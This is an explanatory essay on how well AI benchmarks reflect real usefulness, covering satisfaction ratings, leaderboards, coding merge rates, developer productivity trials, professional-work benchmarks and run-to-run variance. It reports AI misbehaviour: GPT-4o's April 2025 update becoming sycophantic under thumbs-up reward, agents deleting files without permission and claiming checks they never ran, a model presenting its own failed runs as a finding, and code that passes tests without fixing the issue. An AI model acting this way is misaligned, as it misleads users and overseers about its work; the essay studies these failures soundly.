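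Developers seem to have made more progress on the failures that benchmarks do measure. Hong and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, write new replies for the 1,000 cases, and a model trained on user preferences judged the results. The judge rated 54.8% of the new replies satisfactory where the original problem was a factual error, but only 32.8% where it was length and 32.4% where it was formatting. The earlier *UXBench* offers similar evidence. Newer models tended to score better with its trained judge, but the correlation with release date was only 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.85). Both judges were trained on data from users of a single Chinese assistant, so they may undervalue styles that people elsewhere prefer.

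Factual errors could make up much more than 7% of an assistant's failures, because a collection of complaints like this one would miss errors that nobody noticed. Anyone can see that a reply is too long, but many users can't spot a false statement, as the British medical trial showed.

The selection rules out other conclusions too. Without a matching sample of ordinary sessions, the cases can't show how often the assistant fails. Because common tasks were capped, the percentages don't reflect normal use, and with only 17 cases about programming, they provide little evidence about coding assistants. The mix of complaints also depends on which assistant people were using, since a long-winded one will attract more complaints about length. The counts also don't measure harm, and one wrong drug dose can matter more than a hundred rambling replies.

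### Why people disagree about the same answer

One person planning a trip may want a single hotel recommendation, while another wants five with prices and directions. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to know whom a reply is for. They used 6,474 replies from conversations in which 90 people planned recipes, gifts, travel or learning a skill, and rated each reply from 1 to 5.

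To predict each person's ratings on one kind of task, the researchers gave a language model that person's ratings on other kinds. The model compared replies the person had rated 3 with those rated 4, and those rated 4 with those rated 5, and noted what seemed to make the difference for that person. Predictions based on these notes had a correlation of 0.36 with the actual ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For AI judges given no information about the person, the correlation was between 0.13 and 0.21.

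Some of that gain comes from knowing how strictly a person rates. Reusing a score from the person's own history gave a correlation of 0.33, close to the full method's 0.36. Only the person who received each reply rated it, so the study gives indirect evidence that people would disagree about the same reply. Even 0.36 is a weak correlation and leaves most of the variation in satisfaction unexplained.

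*UXBench Pro* gives a better idea of what people disagree about. It collected pairs of replies where a user had shown a preference for one, and asked AI judges to identify it. When the choice depended mainly on style, general-purpose models picked the user's favourite 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding a short profile of the user, including details such as age, education and how heavily they used AI, improved accuracy on style by about 11 points. The profile didn't help overall when the choice depended on understanding what the user needed.

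Averages can hide these differences. When the seven assistants received the user's profile before replying, the trained judge preferred that reply in 61.3% of comparisons for users who often pressed "dislike", but in only 39.5% for users who rarely gave feedback. A developer who saw only the overall figure of 45.2% might conclude that profiles make replies worse and drop a feature that helps some users.

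### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies also use satisfaction to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened when the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT.

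The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were geared to pleasing the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

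Before OpenAI released the update, its offline tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. The company's expert testers hadn't identified sycophancy as such, but some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

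The user trial was poorly suited to detecting this fault. It measured side-by-side preferences, patterns of use, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also the source of the new training reward. If people reward agreement when they press the button, a model trained to earn thumbs-up will become more agreeable and do well in the trial. A good result then shows that the training worked, but not whether the model has become more useful.

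The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably added to the effect. No published experiment separates these causes, so we don't know how much of the damage came from user feedback. But the episode shows that a model can pass a user trial and still be bad enough to withdraw within days.

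In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy.

### Whether people prefer flattery that harms them

Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from the other changes in a model update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how common flattery is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they are in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models told the poster they were not.

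In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute of this kind and then read an AI reply that either supported the person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set up either to take their side or not. The researchers randomly assigned each person to only one of the two models.

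After the live conversation, people whose model had taken their side felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated the replies 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. A company that tested the two models on ratings or intended return visits would have chosen the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues report the same drop in willingness to make amends in the version published in *Science* in March 2026, which has three experiments and 2,405 participants.

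The evidence that the flattering model served these people worse is weaker than the titles of both versions suggest. In the written disputes, forum voters had at least judged the person to be in the wrong, though they mostly reflect American norms. In the real conflicts, nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, not what they later did or how the relationship fared. The experiments firmly establish that people like a model better when it agrees with them, and that agreement changes their view of a dispute. The harm is plausible, but a study would have to follow people for longer to demonstrate it.

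### Public preference leaderboards

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor enters any request, gets replies from two unnamed models and votes for one, or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. If models *i* and *j* have scores *s<sub>i</sub>* and *s<sub>j</sub>*, then, leaving ties aside,

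P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*s<sub>j</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*)/400</sup>)

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%. Visitors' requests have two advantages over a fixed list of questions. New ones arrive every day, so companies can't prepare the answers in advance, and they are at least requests that somebody chose to make.

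*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests and found that large companies had advantages. They could test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores is too high on average, even if the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them.

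Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company would benefit from this noise by picking the highest of several scores. Arena's better reply is that the benefit is small. It calculates that choosing the best of 50 tests adds about 11 points once each has 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as people cast new votes after the release. Singh and colleagues' simulation, however, gives a gain of about 50 points from only 20 versions.

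Much of this disagreement comes from what each side simulated. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objection, describes a test with identical submissions, where the winner wins only by luck. Singh and colleagues assumed that the versions differ in strength, so choosing the highest scorer also tends to find the one voters like most. Fresh votes won't remove the part of the gain that comes from these real differences. Arena considers that part legitimate because helping companies find their best model is part of its purpose. This is reasonable if "best" means most popular with Arena's voters. But a company that can try 27 versions can also find the one with the most pleasing manner, which may not be the most useful.

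Something close to this happened with Llama 4. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said that Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard.

The second main criticism concerns unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than a third between them. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site, but it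 does show that training can improve a score of this type without a comparable improvement elsewhere. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and they disclose that the study grew out of their dissatisfaction with how Arena had treated one of those models.

Arena has adopted some of the proposed reforms. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, provides for a public list of retired models. If a company tested a model privately before release, the model's score is labelled "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Arena has also filtered out people with abnormal voting patterns since September 2025. But it hasn't accepted the demand Singh and colleagues put first, that it publish every score. Companies may still test several versions, with no fixed limit, and receive the results privately.

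Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked agents without pairwise votes. It assigns models to sessions at random and observes how people react. The current index combines four measures: whether users confirm that the task is done, whether they praise or complain, whether the model deals with corrections, and how reliably it uses the command line. Such measures also need maintenance. Until 30 September, the corrections measure counted only what happened after a user objected, so it gave no credit to a model that got things right the first time.

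In October, Arena added an index of misconduct, based on 90,000 real sessions with 27 models. Even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't run. A user who believes such a claim has good reason to confirm that the task is done, so a session that counts against the model on the misconduct index could count in its favour on the other index.

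## From a passing score to economic value

Programmers can run tests on an agent's code instead of relying on its claim that the job is done. But code that passes its tests has no value to a project until somebody accepts it, and using an agent is only worthwhile if prompting it and checking and repairing its work take less time than doing the job by hand. Researchers have measured whether projects accept agents' code and whether using agents saves programmers time. They have also built benchmarks from other kinds of paid work, in which experts compare a model's output with a professional's.

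### Passing the tests and getting merged

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source software projects. An agent receives an issue and the project's code from before the issue was fixed, then edits the code. It succeeds if the edited code passes automated tests. People checked the tests beforehand to remove any that would reject a valid fix, but they missed some. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score as of June 2026, at 95.0%, although some of the fixes may have been in models' training data.

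The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into the official code. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often maintainers would merge the changes that agents write for this benchmark. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The changes covered 95 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change.

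Maintainers can disagree about whether a change is good enough, so METR measured how strict these four were. It gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally merged, and they accepted 68%. METR then divided every merge rate by 0.68, so that 100% means doing as well as the human changes. For example, if the maintainers would merge a model's changes for 34% of issues, its adjusted rate is 50%. Merge rates were on average 35 percentage points below test scores before the adjustment and 24 points below after it. After the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests.

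Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones. They may have recognised some of the human changes, which are part of the projects they maintain, and that would make the agents look worse by comparison. This can't have happened often, or they would have accepted more than 68% of the human changes. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the agents' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

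Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the issue or contained bugs. Others fixed it but broke something else, and some worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of problems varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 replaced many test failures with changes that maintainers rejected only for quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality. A test score largely doesn't reflect that last improvement, because tests check what code does, not how it is written.

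The agents had only one attempt at each issue, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and submits a revised version. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't produce mergeable work, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. A maintainer who asks an agent to follow the project's naming rules might have an acceptable version minutes later. But someone still has to read the code and write the comment, so the test score overstates what a project gets without further human work. METR did make the review easier for the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect from a contributor.

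All five models are now old. A newer benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, tests whether a change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The best models still fall well short of this stricter standard, but the gap between 95% and 49% doesn't show how many passing changes a maintainer would refuse, because the tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Verified.

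### Whether AI saves developers time

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to test whether AI tools made experienced open-source developers faster. Sixteen developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Yet the developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, as Willison reports. A survey of the same people would therefore have found a substantial benefit.

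The best models at the time could resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR thinks its later findings about merging make the slowdown slightly less surprising, because a developer who has to clean up code that passes its tests may not save any time. But the trial is weak evidence about other programmers. Fortune notes that the sample was small and specialised, and people who know their code very well probably have less to gain from help with it.

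METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The results of the two trials were as follows, with negative numbers meaning that AI saved time:

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
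| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so the data are consistent with either a useful time saving or a small slowdown. METR (2026) considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

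Randomisation can't correct for this because it only applies to the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI would save no time on five of them and 90% of the time on the other five. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will find that AI saves no time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. Some participants didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

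Another problem was measuring time when developers ran several agents at once. If a developer starts an agent on one task and spends 30 of the next 40 minutes on another, it isn't clear whether the first task took 40 minutes or 10. Developers told METR that they found it hard to report their time. They also said that having AI changed which tasks they attempted and how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Comparing the time per task misses any value from these changes.

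METR believes that AI probably sped developers up by more than the follow-up estimated. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, offers some support. It estimates a time saving of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The tasks that developers held back from the experiment were presumably of that sort. But the 12% comes only from tasks they were willing to risk doing without AI, so the saving on the tasks they held back remains unknown.

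To reduce these problems, METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, giving everyone the same fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. It has also used surveys. In one published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March. Clawdbytes (2026) reports that seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase. The researchers could check the public output of two of them, and both seemed to have overstated their gains substantially. Developers in the first trial also thought they had got faster when they had slowed down, so such estimates are weak evidence of the size of the benefit. But controlled trials get harder to run as people come to depend on AI, because it is harder to recruit a group that will work without it.

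### GDPval

Most other work has no tests that a program can run. OpenAI's 2025 benchmark GDPval uses a professional's finished work as the standard instead. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) put the average time for a human expert at seven hours. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a spreadsheet of prices. In another, a sound technician draws up a one-page stage plan for a touring band.

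Teams of experts wrote the tasks, and other experts in the field grade the work. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that a grader sees the task and two pieces of work, one by the model and one by a person, without knowing which is which. The grader picks the better one or declares a tie. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did at least as well as the professional on nearly half the tasks, according to The Decoder. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

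The latest models appear in a different version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which compares models' outputs with each other and turns the results into scores like Arena's. Claude Opus 5.5 led in November 2026 with 1,866. Brand and Burnham point out that this version doesn't include the professionals' work, so it can't measure how often a model matches them.

GDPval leaves out much of the work that surrounds a task in an office. The model receives the relevant information in the instructions and accompanying files, or can find it on the web. It doesn't have to find out what the client wants, pick the current spreadsheet out of a folder of old ones, or know the company's policy on discounts. It also submits its work only once. About 5% of the tasks, such as forecasting the energy market for the first half of 2025, are written from a point in time that has now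 passed. These have become easier because a model with web access can look up what happened.

Winning a comparison doesn't mean that the work is ready to use. If a model and a professional both make mistakes in a quote, the grader can prefer the model's version, but a manager would still have to correct it. The model might also lose because its spreadsheet is less attractive, even though the figures are right. OpenAI calculated that the models it first tested were about 100 times faster and cheaper than the experts, but The Decoder notes that this counts only the time and fees for running the model, not the work people do to review the results, ask for changes and put them to use.

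### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed on Upwork, including architectural drawings, animations, 3D models and audio. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5. An agent gets the client's brief and the files needed for the job, and its score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

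In the original method, three trained evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. This judgment is closer to a sale than choosing between two unlabelled documents is, but no actual client decides whether to pay.

The index excludes projects that require talking to the client, physical labour, or a long wait to see whether the work succeeded, as with improving a website's search ranking. Evaluators must also be able to judge the output by looking or listening, so design and multimedia work dominate. The results therefore have little bearing on tutoring, customer service or most legal work.

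The best agent completed only 2.5% of projects at first, which is six out of 240. Evaluators described 45.6% of the failures as poor-quality work, often at an amateur's level, and found missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. The leading score has risen quickly since then:

| Date | Best model or agent | Projects completed to standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch, late 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
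| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The latest figure comes from comparisons that Anthropic published with the model, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Some of the earlier increase reflects changes to the test setup that helped the agents. According to Brand and Burnham, the original tests had a one-hour limit and didn't come with much of the relevant software installed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. The budget had also risen from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. These changes make the test more like the way people use agents now, but they also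 mean that the whole rise can't be attributed to the models.

In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Neither score measured the share of paid work that AI could do at the time. The gap reflects differences in both the tasks and the grading standards, and both benchmarks' main scores exclude the cost of finding and fixing failures.

### When checking costs more than it saves

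Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the person spends 5 minutes writing instructions and then checks the result. The agent succeeds 70% of the time, and when it fails, the person repairs the work or starts again. If *w* is the time for instructions, *c* the time for checking, *r* the time for repair after a failure, and *p* the success rate, then

average time per task = *w* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*r*

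The time the agent spends working doesn't count, provided the person can do something else in the meantime. The same success rate can then lead to a saving or a loss (all times are in minutes):

| Type of task | Checking | Repair | Average time | Compared with 60 minutes by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes are easy to see | 10 | 60 | 33 | 27 saved |
| Mistakes are hard to see | 40 | 60 | 63 | 3 lost |
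| Mistakes are hard to see and to undo | 40 | 90 | 72 | 12 lost |

If *h* is the time by hand, the agent breaks even at a success rate of

*p* = 1 − (*h* − *w* − *c*)/*r*

This comes to 25% for the top row, 75% for the middle row and 83% for the bottom row. A 70% success rate is therefore far more than enough for the first task, where mistakes are easy to see, but too low for the other two. A benchmark that reports only the success rate leaves out other numbers a firm needs.

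Long projects can be worth giving to an agent at much lower success rates if someone can check the work quickly. This is one reason an agent with a low score can have economic value. For example, the average project in the Remote Labor Index takes a person 29 hours. If instructions and checking take two hours in total, and the person has to redo every failed project from scratch, the agent breaks even at a success rate of about 7%, before the cost of running it.

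The calculation so far assumes that the person catches every failure. Suppose instead that, on the task where mistakes seemed easy to see, one failure in five goes unnoticed and causes ten hours of extra work later. Undetected failures then affect 6% of all tasks and add an average of 36 minutes per task. The average time rises from 33 minutes to about 65, so the person loses time instead of saving it.

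Some failures are easy to miss. In one Remote Labor Index project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude shape without textures. The client would have had to open the 3D model to find out. In a test by Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

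Failed work can also be worth keeping. If a person can repair the failures in the top row in 15 minutes instead of starting again, the average time falls to under 20 minutes. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. The leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected every piece or sent it back for changes. The time such work saves depends on whether meeting the remaining 35% takes minutes or hours, which the score doesn't show.

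Epoch found that it could largely hand over one task, basic chart-making. It removed this exercise from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. In a November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models, including these two, met the standard for employees.

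The Remote Labor Index separately measures cost savings, but it counts each failed project as a saving of zero. This is accurate only if the client can recognise the failure for free and then pays a freelancer the usual price. If checking costs anything, a failed project leaves the client worse off than hiring the freelancer from the start.

### Right order, wrong level

A benchmark that misstates how useful models are can still be good enough for a shortlist if it puts them in the right order. A test of an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index shows how this can happen. The Center for AI Safety set the judge's threshold so that its overall acceptance rate for four older models matched the human one, and then tried it on two newer models:

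| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge made both models look more than twice as capable as they were. Yet the rank correlation between its results and the human ones was 0.90, where 1 means exactly the same order. A ranking that accurate helps a developer tell whether a new version is better than the last. But the correlation is based on only six models, and the judge graded the same type of work as the people did. The result shows that a flawed grader can rank models well. It doesn't show that scores on exam questions can predict which model will be more useful in an office.

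The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, which allows a broader comparison. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Fable 5.1 slightly behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The three models came in a similar order on the Remote Labor Index, where Scale Labs listed them at 21.25%, 20.83% and 17.92%. The top two differ by a single project. Fable 5.2, released in November, scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on both measures.

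Fable 5.2's lead was much larger on the Remote Labor Index than in capability scores, though. Hinchcliffe gives capability scores of about 174 for Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra, with overlapping margins of error. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra. A buyer who knew only the capability scores might have picked the right model, but couldn't have predicted how many more projects it would complete.

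In METR's merge study, even the ranking of the models changed when maintainers' decisions replaced the benchmark's tests as the measure of success. For each of five models, METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which the model would succeed half the time. GPT-5 came second under the tests, at 39 minutes, but fell to 2 minutes under the maintainers' decisions, tying for last with a model released a year earlier. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates is about 0.46. The estimates are rough because most of the tasks were of similar length. However, maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, which plausibly explains its drop.

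Tests based on professional work can also rank models differently. Opus 5.5 scored 36 points more than Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, which implies that it would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. Their margins of error overlap. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 5.5. The two tests use different tasks and graders, so both results could be correct. If so, a firm that produces 3D models would have good reason to prefer Fable 5.2, while one that mostly writes reports might see little difference.

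An overall ranking can also differ from the ranking within a particular field. When GPT-6 Astra first took the lead on the Epoch index, it was ahead of Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering benchmarks. In the medical trial and *ChatBench*, a model's score when working alone was also a poor guide to how well people did with its help.

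Brand and Burnham expect progress on benchmarks of professional work to go along with real usefulness, which seems reasonable when models' scores are far apart. An agent that completes 41% of freelance projects is very likely to be more useful for such work than one that completes 2.5%. But buyers usually choose between models with similar scores, and small differences in setup can change how those models rank. Digital Applied describes three agent systems that used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, and scored between 50.2% and 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a related coding benchmark.

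Models with the same score can also cost different amounts to run, and the price per token doesn't reliably predict the difference. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2. But Franzen reports that at nearly identical scores on FrontierCode 2.0, the average task cost $12.82 with Opus and $6.72 with Fable. At its maximum effort setting, Fable cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than at the next setting down.

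## Where variation between runs comes from and how errors build up over many steps

Whether an agent saves time depends on its success rate, which is an average over runs that can end differently. Random sampling causes some of this variation, but agents remain inconsistent even when developers switch random sampling off. Longer tasks make the problem worse because each extra step is another chance for a run to go wrong.

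### Why the same request can produce different results

Sampling is the most obvious source of variation. Setting the temperature to zero turns sampling off, so the software always picks the most probable token, but the same request still often produces different replies.

Variation between runs can begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10<sup>20</sup>, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. A large model performs billions of additions for each token. Rounding seldom changes which token scores highest, but it can when two candidates are nearly tied.

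*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why the order of the additions changes. The main cause, according to a passage that Willison quotes, is the changing load on the server. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, which tends to be larger at busy times, and the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. A reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, even though no information leaks between their requests. Engineers had usually blamed graphics chips, whose many processors finish their parts of a calculation in an unpredictable order, but most of a model's calculations don't depend on which processor finishes first.

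Morph (2026) reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs. When the software added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all the outputs matched, with an overhead of about 34%.

Agents also depend on tools and environments that don't always respond the same way. A search may return new results, or a web page may load too slowly for the agent's next click. Even a deterministic model would then receive different input and could take a different next step.

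Ambiguous instructions increase the effect of these differences. If a user asks an agent to tidy up a spreadsheet, the agent might delete the empty rows in one run and reformat the columns in another. Both are reasonable, but a grader that checks for reformatted columns will fail the first run.

### How far scores move

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary when the same test is repeated. They combined three models with two scaffolds and tested each combination at temperature zero and at the temperature recommended by the model's developer. They ran each of these 12 set-ups ten times on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 trajectories. The gap between a set-up's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Most researchers run a benchmark only once, so a reported improvement of two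 or three points may be due to chance.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier. In the simpler scaffold, it also lowered the average score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral 2's average hardly changed.

Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than the total score does, because lucky successes and unlucky failures largely cancel out over 500 tasks. In the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% at its recommended temperature. Over five runs per task, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on about 37% of tasks. Devstral 2, the strongest of the three models, had mixed results on 27% of tasks in the simpler scaffold.

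The study tested open-weight models from 2025, which are well behind the current leaders. A model that scores 95% has less room to vary. On 500 tasks, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed about 1 point if chance affects each task independently, compared with 0.7 to 1.8 points in the study. Scores could vary more again on a harder benchmark. The study also used scaffolds that kept the whole history of a run in the model's context. Many products summarise the history when it gets long, and differences between summaries could add variation.

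### How a different word becomes a different strategy

A model chooses each token based on all the tokens before it, so one different token changes the probabilities of all the later ones. Two DeepSWE-preview runs on the same task typically differed by the fifth token at the recommended temperature, and by the 56th at a temperature of zero. Across the models, runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

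Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task at a temperature of zero. The agent had to change Paginator, a part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages, so that a program could loop through the pages directly. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other.

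In the first run, the agent searched a single file. In the second, it searched a whole directory, got different results, and analysed the code's structure more carefully. Both runs reached the right file, but the first put the new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax, while the second solved the task. The runs' opening sentences meant much the same thing, but the difference between them mattered because different commands followed, and each command's output became part of what the model read before its next step.

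Still, the 94th token didn't make failure inevitable, since the agent in the first run had found the right file and could have put the code in the right place. Runs presumably also diverge early on tasks that an agent solves every time, because a bug can have several good fixes. Finding the decision that made a run fail therefore requires reading past the point where it diverged from another run.

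### What makes computer-use agents inconsistent

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tries to find out which sources of variation matter most by removing them separately. It uses OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks in which agents look at the screen, click and type. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

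To remove the randomness from three fairly small open models, the researchers set the temperature to zero and used software whose output doesn't depend on batch size. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL. The models were still far from consistent. UI-TARS succeeded in 29.0% of individual runs, so if its runs had been identical, it would have solved 29.0% of the tasks in all three, not 20.5%. Much of the remaining variation presumably came from the environment. Making the models follow one fixed plan in every run didn't reliably help either.

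Small changes in the environment also lowered the success rates of stronger models. When two of the three runs took place on a desktop that differed only cosmetically, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate over all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell by about 4 points, and Kimi K2.5's, which was already low, barely changed.

To test the effect of ambiguity, the researchers used the grading script to rewrite the instructions so that they spelled out what counted as success. They then tried to steady the agents' strategies by giving them plans drawn from their successes and failures in earlier runs. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in all three runs:

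| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Clarified instructions and a refined plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 42.4% |

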